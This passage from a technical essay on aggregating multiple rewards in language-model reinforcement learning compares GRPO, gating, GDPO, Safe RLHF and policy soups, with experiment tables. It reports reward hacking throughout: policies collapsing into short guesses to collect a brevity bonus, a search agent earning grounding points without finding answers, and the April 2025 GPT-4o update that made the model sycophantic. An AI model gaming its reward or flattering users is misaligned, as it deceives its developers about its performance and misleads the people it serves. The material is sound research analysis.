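In the model, the auxiliary-seeking action always earns the auxiliary reward. This is realistic for brevity, since any policy can write a short answer, but less so for tone or good citations. If the action earned the auxiliary reward only with probability $s$ when it didn't earn both, the factor $(1-\rho)$ in the gap would become $(s-\rho)$. The sum then favours whichever reward is easier to earn. On simple arithmetic with a demanding style reward, correctness would be easier, and the policy would neglect style.

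The model also has no action that reliably earns both rewards. If the rewards were simply added, an action that earned both with probability $q$ and otherwise neither would beat the auxiliary-seeking action once $q$ exceeded $(1+\eta)/2$, or 55% when η is 0.1. Something like this seems to have happened when Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on problems chosen to suit Llama models, with a bonus for answers under 128 tokens. The policy learned to reason within the limit, and its accuracy was roughly 55% to 62%, compared with 77% when they rewarded only correctness. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B resorted to guessing without reasoning and got under 30% right. More capable models may therefore avoid settling for the auxiliary reward alone on tasks that they can solve briefly.

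The analysis also leaves out the KL penalty, which would stop the policy from abandoning the primary-seeking action completely. At the exact optimum, a reward gap of 0.09 with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of the auxiliary-seeking action by only about 2.5. But when Li and colleagues added a KL penalty to the plain sum, a β of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse, and a β of 1 kept the policy from learning much.

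Finally, the aggregation rule has to give credit for auxiliary success alone. This excludes the minimum and the product, which are identical for yes-or-no rewards and give credit only when a response earns both. In the model, both actions then have the same average reward, so training favors neither. Wang and colleagues also intended their log-sigmoid sum to act as an AND, but it gives no protection here. With yes-or-no rewards, each transformed score takes only two values, so the total rises by the same amount for either success. GRPO's rescaling then makes it equivalent to a plain sum.

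### Why a small weight may not protect accuracy

The condition $\rho\,w_P > w_A$ suggests that developers can solve the problem simply by choosing weights that reflect what they want. This works in the model with exact policy gradients, where the policy settles on the primary-seeking action whenever $w_A/w_P < \rho$.

GRPO can undo the weighting because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a very hard problem. None is right, and two are short enough to earn a brevity bonus of 0.1. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so the short answers get an advantage of +1.73. They would get the same advantage with a bonus of 0.001. If one of the other six answers had been right and earned 0.9, the mean would be 0.1375 and the short wrong answers would get a negative advantage. The small weight therefore works only if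 at least one answer in the group is right.

On hard problems, groups with no right answer are common. With ρ at 0.3, incompatible rewards and a policy already inclined towards the auxiliary reward, Li and colleagues found that the auxiliary-seeking action won at every weight they checked, down to a thousandth of the primary one. A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems, so one weight has to work for all of them. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would let the weights control how much each reward counts again. The researchers trained models this way only with equal weights, and those runs collapsed, so the more promising combination of no division and a small auxiliary weight remains untested.

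### Paying the auxiliary reward only after success

Their own remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), picks one reward as the anchor and pays for the other only when a response earns the anchor. With correctness $R_P$ as the anchor and one auxiliary reward $R_A$, the formula is

$$R_{\text{TAG}} = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

The experiments used a λ of 1. Here is how it compares with two other rules:

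| Response | Sum | Minimum or product | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right and long | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right and short | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the three-action model, this reverses the result. A second theorem shows that the policy converges to the primary-seeking action for any positive λ if ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

TAG can also choose the anchor automatically. It trains a separate copy of the starting model on each reward for 300 steps, then measures the KL divergence per token between each copy and the starting model. The reward whose copy diverged least becomes the anchor. The idea is that an exploitable reward tends to pull the policy into behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, such as nine-token answers to maths problems. The divergence is measured on text written by the trained copy, so it is larger when the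 copy's new behaviour is rarer in the starting model. On Qwen3-4B, the brevity copy had a divergence of 4.18 and the correctness copy 1.01. TAG chose correctness as the anchor in every setting.

Low drift is weak evidence that a reward deserves trust. A reward that gave every response the same score would produce no advantages, leave its copy of the model unchanged, and therefore be chosen as the anchor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true reward. Most developers already know whether correctness or brevity is their main goal and can choose the anchor themselves.

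### What happened in training

The main experiments trained Qwen3 models on hard maths problems with a 512-token limit and a brevity reward for answers under 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained on the sum gave the answer 1 in eight tokens, with no working. The right answer is 4. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, where pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four answers is right:

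| Reward | pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Answers both right and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

The token limit probably explains the untrained model's very low score, since its answers averaged 497 tokens and many must have been cut off. Rewarding correctness alone is the more useful baseline. TAG scored about five points lower than that baseline on pass@4 and shortened answers by 44%.

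The plain sum, the weighted sum and the minimum all led to nine-token guesses, but for different reasons. Scored by the plain sum, the collapsed policy averages 1.21 points per answer and the TAG policy 1.14, so the reward itself favored the collapse. Scored by the weighted sum, the collapsed policy averages only 0.28, while the policy trained on correctness alone would average 0.47. The weights ranked these two policies correctly, but GRPO still arrived at the much lower-scoring one. The same happened with the minimum, which gives 0.21 for its own policy and 0.33 for TAG's.

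The last two cases are failures of optimisation more than of the reward, and they support the idea of lock-in. Once a policy only guesses, it no longer writes the longer solutions it would need in order to improve. TAG differs from the minimum only in giving half credit to correct but long answers, which presumably keeps the policy reasoning while it learns to be brief.

Another result points the same way. In a method adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about 20 steps once at least half the answers were short. From then on the policy trained on correctness alone, yet it still finished with nine-token guesses and a pass@4 of 0.222. (This version did not allow negative weights, which would have pushed the policy back towards longer answers.)

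Short wrong answers are still common with TAG. After training with it, about 37% of Qwen3-4B's answers were short and wrong, compared with 8% after training on correctness alone. The gate gives no reward to a wrong answer, whether short or long. The policy would probably have got many of these problems wrong anyway, since overall accuracy fell only from 50.3% to 43.8%.

The researchers also tried rewarding programs both for passing their tests and for running in under 60 milliseconds. On Qwen3-4B, pass@4 was 0.593 with the tests alone, 0.350 with the sum and 0.595 with TAG. TAG also reduced the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the brevity reward lowered accuracy less, from 70.8% with correctness alone to 57.9% with the sum and 66.3% with TAG.

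Some of the most dramatic results come from unsound rewards. In one setting, the auxiliary reward imitated a faulty grader by rewarding any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems had one. Adding it to the correctness reward at full weight lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@4 to 0.041. A weight of 0.1 kept pass@4 at 0.616, but the same weight failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the sum matched correctness-only training for most of the run before accuracy collapsed to 4.4%, so a short trial run might have made it look safe.

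All these experiments have an obvious primary reward that a program can check. Helpfulness and safety are harder to rank. With safety as the anchor and λ at 1, a safe but useless refusal would earn 0.5 and a dangerous answer 0, whereas OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety gives both responses 0. But because refusing would reliably earn half the maximum, the policy would gain from attempting a fully helpful answer only if that answer had more than a 50% chance of being safe. Li and colleagues leave tasks with several primary rewards, or none, to future work.

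### A search agent with five rewards

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, reports the same kind of failure outside a controlled experiment. The model was a 4-billion-parameter agent that answered questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Its reward included an F1 score for correctness, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, and a bonus for grounding, meaning that the words of the answer appeared in the retrieved text. The reward also subtracted penalties for the number of searches, for repeated searches and for malformed ones.

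At step 500, the agent's answers to held-out questions exactly matched the reference about 26.8% of the time. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The run broke down around step 1,302 with very long, truncated responses. When Verma doubled the maximum length, the breakdown recurred at step 1,416, which suggests the length limit was not the cause.

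Verma concludes that the agent was earning easy points for looking like a good researcher. He describes an agent that learned to search a lot, but the log shows only about one search per question by step 1,000, which is more consistent with the penalties on searching. An agent that searches once and copies words from the result can get a good grounding score and avoid most of the penalties without finding the answer.

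The fix was another gate:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,(\text{grounding bonus} - \text{penalties})$$

When $F_1$ is 0, the auxiliary part disappears. At 0.5 it counts for 31% of its full value and at 1 for 73%, so partly right answers get part of the bonus. *LexiHorizon* (2026), a paper on long searches, similarly multiplies its bonus for search effort by the score for the answer. Verma's version also removes the penalties for a completely wrong answer, however wasteful the search was. The gate can't help on tasks so hard that almost every answer scores zero.

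The evidence for this fix is weaker than it first appears. In a later comparison, a version without the gate declined but did not collapse, while a version with only the correctness reward collapsed and made far too many searches. The auxiliary rewards therefore seem to have helped even without a gate. Two evaluations of the same final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, also gave different averages, 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma could not reconcile them, and the gap is slightly larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%.

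### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it on April 28 because it had made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model's responses flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

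OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

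Adding a new signal can weaken an old one's influence even if the old one's weight stays the same. Under GRPO, adding an uncorrelated reward with the same spread raises the standard deviation of the combined reward by a factor of 1.41, so a given difference in the old reward contributes about 29% less to the advantage. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI did not say which algorithm it had used. Its post also did not identify the primary signal or give the weights or formula for combining the signals.

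The post also does not report results from removing one change at a time, so the cause remains uncertain. The ratings may have been a flawed reward in themselves, since OpenAI notes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. In that case, the episode was partly ordinary reward hacking, in which the policy exploited a bias in one signal, and combining the signals made this worse by diluting the one that had opposed the bias. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases.

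The checks before release were poorly suited to catching either problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because its other evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial seemed to like it. Such trials partly rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. To tell the explanations apart, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model twice, once without the ratings and once with the ratings but a larger weight on the primary signal.

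## How much control do separate rewards give over the trade-off?

A developer who keeps rewards separate can weight each one, set a limit on one of them, or train a policy for each reward and mix the policies afterwards. These settings are easy to change, but they give control only if the finished policy responds as the developer intended. For example, halving the weight on brevity should make answers somewhat longer.

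### Normalising each reward before adding

Under GRPO, weights don't act alone, because the algorithm divides the weighted total by its spread within each group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalising each reward within the group first and only then applying the weights and adding:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,j}$ is reward $k$ for response $j$, and the mean and standard deviation cover the responses to one prompt. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. DeepMind had also normalised Sparrow's scores separately, but using running averages.

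Suppose the policy writes two responses, and there are two yes-or-no rewards. The worse response earns nothing, while the better one earns either one reward or both:

| Total rewards | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the spread | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |

GRPO reinforces the better response equally in both cases. GDPO reinforces it twice as strongly when it earns both rewards, because each reward contributes 0.71. (The standard deviation here divides by one less than the number of responses.)

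Leaving out the division also distinguishes the two cases. Liu and colleagues prefer GDPO because it produces many more distinct advantages in larger groups, but having more of them isn't necessarily better. They also overstate what GDPO can distinguish. In one of their examples, two responses earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second, so all three total 1. They say GDPO would give these responses non-zero advantages, but with equal weights every advantage is zero, because the first reward contributes +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15 and the second contributes the opposite.

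A more useful property of GDPO is that a reward with a small weight has a small effect. In the earlier group of eight wrong answers, two are short enough to earn a brevity bonus. GRPO gives those two an advantage of 1.73 whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.001. GDPO multiplies 1.73 by the weight after normalising, which gives 0.17 or 0.0017. The batch-wide step then rescales every group by the same factor, so this group has little influence compared with groups that contain a right answer.

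### What GDPO changed in practice

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and one for the right format. The results are averages over five runs. With 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With 3 billion, GDPO was 1.7 percentage points higher in accuracy and 0.6 points higher in correct formatting.

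These gains may come largely from rescaling. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so a plain sum favoured correctness. When the researchers used GRPO without dividing by the spread, the smaller model never learned the format. A GRPO run with a larger weight on format would have shown whether GDPO does more than correct the scales.

The rewards in the mathematics experiment were on equal scales, with one point for a right answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, the hardest benchmark:

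| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO kept more answers within the length limit than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and three models. It also generally lost less accuracy, scoring higher in 10 comparisons and tying in one. Both methods maximised the length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered with GDPO, but with GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps on the smallest model.

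On programming problems with two rewards, training with GDPO led to test pass rates 1 to 3 percentage points higher than training with GRPO. When the researchers added a third reward for running without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO led to fewer errors in the programs and fewer overlong responses.

### Why a weight can have so little effect

A developer may not want to weight correctness and length equally, so Liu and colleagues lowered the length weight for the 7-billion-parameter model. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and not always in the expected direction. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They conclude that weights are unreliable when one reward is much easier to earn than another, which fits the proof that symmetric rules favour the easier reward.

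A simplified calculation suggests why the effect appeared so late. Suppose the policy can solve a problem at length with probability $p_L$, or briefly with probability $p_S$. A weighted sum favours the brief answer when

$$p_S + w > p_L$$

The two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so with a weight of 1 the brief answer never loses. With a weight of 0.5, it loses only on problems where the longer answer is more than 50 percentage points more accurate. Few problems are likely to have such a large gap, so halving the weight changes almost nothing, even though the policy is responding correctly to the formula.

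Paying the length reward only for right answers works better. The brief answer then has the higher average reward when

$$p_S(1 + w) > p_L$$

With a weight of 1, a brief answer has to be right at least half as often as a long one, and with a weight of 0.25, at least 80% as often. If guessing is right 5% of the time and working through the problem 30%, guessing now earns 0.10 and working earns 0.30. (With yes-or-no correctness, this is the same rule as Trust-Anchored Gating, apart from a constant factor.)

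The table shows what happened on AIME with equal weights. The untrained model was right 55.4% of the time.

| Length reward | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over the limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Paid only to right answers | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The policies used more tokens on harder problems. On the easier MATH benchmark, fewer than 3% of answers were overlong. The conditional reward with GDPO was the only combination that beat the untrained model's accuracy on AIME. With GRPO, the conditional reward helped on AIME but slightly lowered accuracy on three of the other four benchmarks.

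The weight also became a usable control, since reducing it from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong answers with both algorithms. To get this control, the developer has to decide which reward takes priority, which is easy for correctness and length but harder for helpfulness and safety.

### Adjusting the signal during training

Three later methods change how strongly training responds to each prompt or reward. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the ordinary weighted total but divide it by a measure of how closely the rewards move together:

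$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l} \rho_{kl}}}$$

$R_j$ is the total reward for response $j$, and $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$ within the group. For two rewards, the denominator is 1.41 if they are uncorrelated and 2 if they are identical, so counting the same reward twice doesn't double the advantage. All responses in a group share the denominator, so CorrGRPO never changes which response to a prompt has the higher advantage. It changes how much each prompt counts, while the developer's weights still set the relative importance of the rewards within the group.

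The formula has a weakness when rewards conflict. Suppose one response earns only helpfulness, with weight 1, and another earns only safety, with weight 0.5. The correlation is −1, so the sum under the root is zero and only a tiny constant prevents division by zero. With the constant in Hu and colleagues' code, the advantages would be about ±250. This matters because developers need to balance opposed rewards, though limits on the size of an update might contain the damage.

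With seven rewards, CorrGRPO beat GRPO and GDPO at programming at all four model sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model's average pass rate was 51.5% with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. Hu and colleagues also trained agents with equal rewards for completing the user's task and for resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On a benchmark not used in training, a 7-billion-parameter agent completed 64.8% of ordinary tasks before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 59.8% after CorrGRPO. CorrGRPO was not safer on every measure, since attacks in the training environment succeeded against this agent 1.3% of the time after CorrGRPO and 0.3% after GRPO.

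In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) change the balance between rewards because they observe that policies learn some sooner than others. Once nearly every response earns a reward, the remaining variation in that reward may be mostly noise, and GDPO's normalisation scales it up to the size of a useful signal. SAW therefore weights each reward by its standard deviation across the batch divided by its mean. If 90% of responses earn one yes-or-no reward and 10% earn another, these ratios are 0.33 and 3, so the harder reward gets 90% of the weight.

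Adding SAW to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy only slightly, from 33.8% to 34.0% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.6% to 36.6% on a 3-billion-parameter one. On the larger model, GDPO alone scored lower than GRPO (35.6% against 36.3%), so the advantage it showed in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment may not be robust. SAW added under 3% to training time, while a method that compares the rewards' gradients added 159% to 189%.

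A more direct approach is to reduce a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each weight in GDPO by

$$(1 - s_k)^\gamma$$

where $s_k$ is the average of reward $k$ as a fraction of its possible range. If the length reward averages 0.95 and correctness 0.45, a γ of 0.75 makes correctness count six times as much as it otherwise would. With γ at 0, the method is the same as GDPO. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model at several settings, with three runs for each:

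| γ | Correctness reward | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (GDPO) | 0.448 | 0.997 |
| 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.986 |
| 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.966 |
| 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 |

Each increase in γ lowered the length reward and raised correctness, as a control over the trade-off should. On four outside benchmarks, a γ of 0.75 gave an average accuracy of 49.9%, compared with 47.4% for SAW and 42.6% for GDPO. The lead over SAW is within the variation between runs. Answers averaged about 855 tokens with γ at 0.75 and with SAW, compared with 487 for GDPO. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the best γ for accuracy was 0.5, so a developer can't simply copy the setting from one model to another.

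SAW and saturation-aware reweighting both require the minimum value of a reward, and saturation-aware reweighting also requires the maximum. These limits are easy to identify for a pass-or-fail test. Bradley-Terry scores have no such limits, so the developer would have to estimate them, and the estimates would affect the balance between rewards.

Reducing the weight on safety once the policy has nearly mastered it could also be dangerous. If 99% of responses are safe and γ is 0.75, the weight on safety falls to about 3% of its original value, even though the developer may most want to eliminate the unsafe 1%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not require the policy to preserve what it has already learned.

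### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore maximises helpfulness while keeping harm within a set limit.

Crowdworkers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it as safe or unsafe. They then ranked answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings were used to train an ordinary preference model, which the paper calls the reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels were used to train a cost model, in which a higher score means more harm.

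The safety labels give the cost model a meaningful zero, which rankings alone can't provide. Training treats every unsafe answer as more harmful than an imaginary borderline answer with a cost of 0, and every safe answer as less harmful. The sigmoid of the cost then estimates the probability that an answer is unsafe, so a cost of −3 corresponds to about 5% and a cost of 3 to about 95%.

During reinforcement learning, the policy maximises $R - \lambda C$, where $R$ is the helpfulness score, $C$ the cost, and λ a multiplier that the program keeps adjusting. If $\bar C$ is the recent average cost and $L$ the limit, the adjustment is

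$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha \lambda (\bar C - L)$$

In the third round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3. Suppose the average cost is −1, which is 2 above the limit. Then ln λ rises from 0 to 0.08, and λ becomes 1.08. The program divides the update by $1 + \lambda$ to keep its size stable, so the share of the update devoted to reducing harm rises from 50% to 52%. If the cost stayed at −1 for ten adjustments, λ would reach about 4 and the share would be 80%. An average cost of −5 would instead reduce λ from 1 to 0.92 in one adjustment, giving helpfulness a larger share of the update.

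Dai and colleagues applied the method for three rounds to Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot model. On prompts that included many designed to provoke harm, crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.5% after the third round. Both people and GPT-4 also rated the final model more helpful than the original. But each round included new comparisons, and later rounds added new adversarial prompts, so these figures measure the effect of the whole programme more than that of the multiplier.

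The better test of the multiplier compared it with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 to judge the results. Training with weights of 0.5 or less neglected harmlessness, and training with weights of 5 or more neglected helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. This is fairly good evidence that the multiplier saves the developer from having to search for a good fixed weight.

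It is less clear whether the multiplier produces policies that no fixed weight could. Once λ settles, training continues as it would with a fixed weight of that value. The right fixed weight might have been 1.5 or 3, which the researchers did not try, or the policy might benefit from the changes in λ during training. Moskovitz and colleagues' targets for METEOR and intent work on the same principle.

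### A limit on the average is not a guarantee

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't readily enforce that for everything a policy might write, so they replaced it with a limit on the average. The two can differ a lot:

| Policy | Average cost | Estimated share of unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Every response has a cost of −3 | −3 | 5% |
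| Three-quarters have a cost of −5, a quarter a cost of 3 | −3 | 24% |

Both policies meet a limit of −3, because very safe responses to some prompts can offset dangerous ones to others.

Part of the problem is that cost is unbounded. A developer could rule out the second policy by instead limiting the average of σ(C), which is the estimated share of unsafe responses. Separate limits for each category of harm would prevent good results in one category from offsetting bad results in another, though each limit would need its own multiplier and would still apply only to an average.

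The limit also applies to the cost model's estimates rather than to actual harm. In the three rounds, the cost models classified 96%, 85% and 86% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe. A policy can meet the limit by finding harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe, and the multiplier will then fall because the average estimated cost is within the limit.

To block individual responses, the developer has to check them when people use the model. Dai and colleagues recommend checks before and after the model responds. These checks apply to every response, but they are only as reliable as the classifier they use.

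### Choosing the balance after training

Weights and limits both fix the balance before the developer has seen the resulting policy. Before using weight averaging on reward models in WARM, Ramé and colleagues had used it on policies to avoid this. *Rewarded soups* (2023) trains one policy per reward, all starting from the same model, and then averages their parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$$

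The proportions $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. With one policy trained for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, a developer could try a half-and-half mixture, test it, and move to 40:60 if it gives too many dangerous answers. For each new mixture, the developer has to recalculate the parameters and test again, but doesn't have to do any more training.

The reduction in training runs grows with the number of rewards. To try every balance between three rewards in steps of 10%, a developer would need 66 training runs with weighted sums but only three with a soup. If the developer later revises one reward, they only have to retrain the policy for that reward.

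*Personalized soups* (2023), by Jang and colleagues, applies the idea to users with different and sometimes conflicting tastes. It trains a policy for each preference and merges the relevant ones when somebody uses the model. With ten questions of style and two options for each, twenty policies could serve all 1,024 combinations.

*Rewarded soups* shows that averaging the parameters of policies that have stayed close together roughly averages their predictions, as with the reward models in WARM. If this holds for the scores that a language model converts into word probabilities, a soup has roughly the same odds between responses as DeepSeek's student model, which imitates several specialists at once. Under the idealised conditions given for that model, a soup therefore approximates training on a weighted sum of the rewards, with the mixing proportions as the weights. Like the weighted sum,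 it has difficulty selecting a balanced answer such as B in the earlier example.

The mathematical argument for soups assumes that each reward falls off quadratically as the parameters move away from their best values. If reward $i$ falls off equally fast in every direction, at rate $\eta_i$, and the developer values the rewards at $\mu_i$, the best model is a soup with proportions

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\mu_i \eta_i}{\sum_j \mu_j \eta_j}$$

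The best proportions depend on how fast each reward falls off as well as on the developer's priorities. If two rewards matter equally but the second falls off three times as fast, the best mixture is 25:75. The developer won't know these rates, so they would have to find the mixture by testing.

If the rewards fall off at different rates along different parameters, no single set of proportions is ideal. The paper gives an upper bound on how much reward a soup can lose as a result. Suppose each specialist scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other's, for an average of 0.5, and a half-and-half soup averages 0.75. If the two rewards' rates never differ by more than a factor of 2, no model can average more than about 0.78, so the soup is nearly optimal. If they can differ by a factor of 10, the bound is about 0.92, and training on both rewards together might do much better.

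The paper reports that experiments in text generation, image captioning, image generation and simulated locomotion consistently supported the method. Its language experiments used LLaMA-7B with a small set of extra weights for each reward, and took about 4,000 GPU-hours. They are a limited test of conflicting preferences because the policies wrote only 16 to 32 tokens, and the four reward models for the assistant task were all meant to judge whether an answer was adequate. Those reward models came from public collections and differed mostly in how they had been built and trained. The summarisation experiments, which paired a reward for quality with one for faithfulness to the source, are closer to what a developer would face.

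An experiment with image captions also shows that adding a policy to a mixture doesn't help if the policy's own training improved nothing. The starting network had already been trained to maximise a caption metric called CIDEr, and training it on CIDEr again improved neither that score nor the others.

Training a policy only for helpfulness does not discourage dangerous answers, so a mixture that includes this policy may still produce some. The developer can test a single mixture for this before release. If users can choose their own proportions, the developer would have to test the whole range, or fix the safety policy's share and let users adjust only style.

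DeepSeek and a 2026 method called SMOPD both train a student model, which doesn't require the specialists' parameters to stay close together. But the student has one fixed balance, so the developer gives up the main convenience of a soup, which is being able to change the balance without another round of training.

### What it takes to change the balance

Suppose users complain that a finished assistant refuses too many harmless requests. The work needed to correct this depends on where the developer combined helpfulness and safety:

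| Arrangement | What the developer changes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Merged reward model | The labels, or the mix of labels | Train a new reward model, then the policy |
| Separate rewards with weights | The weights | Train the policy |
| Separate rewards with a limit | The limit | Train the policy |
| Soup of policies | The proportions | Average the parameters again |

Every row in the table ends with testing, and only the soup avoids further training of the policy. Changing weights or limits avoids relabelling and training a new reward model, which saves considerable expense when people supply the labels and less when an AI model does. Changing the mix of training prompts, as Bai and colleagues did, also avoids relabelling but still requires training the policy again.

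The arrangements also differ in how well the developer can predict the result. A limit is the most direct, because it applies to a property of the policy as measured by the cost model. The developer can predict little from a weight, as the length experiments showed, unless the easier reward depends on the harder one. With a soup, the developer doesn't need to predict the result, because testing several mixtures takes little compute. With a merged model, the developer has to guess how changing the labels will alter the scores and how the new scores will alter the policy.

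Dai and colleagues also compared their method with a merged reward model. They took the responses from their first round, asked crowdworkers for a single overall preference instead of two separate ones, and trained a policy in the ordinary way. The policy became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. The crowdworkers also found the merged question harder. They agreed 61.7% of the time on the overall preference, against 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. When the researchers checked samples of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. Some of Safe RLHF's advantage may therefore come from asking clearer questions, which a developer could do without a limit or a multiplier.

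## What do separate scores reveal that a single score hides?

Separate scores may also make the reward easier to understand. Suppose a policy becomes oddly cheerful when people ask about their symptoms, and its reward keeps rising. The developer will want to know which criterion raised the reward, whether that criterion's score measures what its name suggests, and what in the answers led to the high scores.

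With separate preference models, a developer can see which criterion's score changed. For example, the log might show that only the "warmth" score went up. But the name "warmth" only describes the data that the model learned from. The developer needs further tests to find out whether the model responds to warmth or to exclamation marks, and still more work to trace a score to something inside the model.

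### A falling score under a rising total

Here is an invented log from a training run that adds three scores with equal weights:

| Step | Helpfulness | Safety | Warmth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 2.05 |
| 200 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 2.23 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 2.32 |

The total rises throughout, while the safety score falls by 0.24. A developer who saw only the last column would think the run was going well. If the reward were the product of the scores, their logarithms would add up in the same way. If it were the minimum, the training log should also record how often each model gave the lowest score.

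Averages reveal a decline only once it has begun. Under GRPO, the next update depends on how the scores vary within a group of responses, and a developer can split that variation between the components. If the total is $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \sum_k w_k \, \mathrm{Cov}(r_k, R)$$

The four responses in the first example have helpfulness scores of 5, 1, 2 and 2 and brevity scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. Helpfulness accounts for 110% of the variance in the total and brevity for −10%. Brevity's share is negative because the responses with high totals tend to be long, so the update favors longer responses even though the reward includes brevity. OpenAI suspected that new signals had weakened its primary one in the GPT-4o update, and a decline in the primary signal's share of the variance would have been one sign of this.

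Separate scores can still be too coarse. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's internal features during training on maths problems. The features that grew along with the reward mostly represented paragraph breaks, new lines and other formatting. Accuracy rose strongly under strict marking but only modestly under lenient marking, so much of the gain came from putting answers in a form the marking program could read. A separate "correctness" score based on strict marking would also have risen, without showing why.

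### One score made from readable parts

A single final number doesn't have to be opaque. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, prompt a language model to rate each response from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as readability, factual accuracy and level of detail. They rescale the ratings to the same average and spread, add the response's length as a further feature, and use logistic regression to find the weights that best predict human choices:

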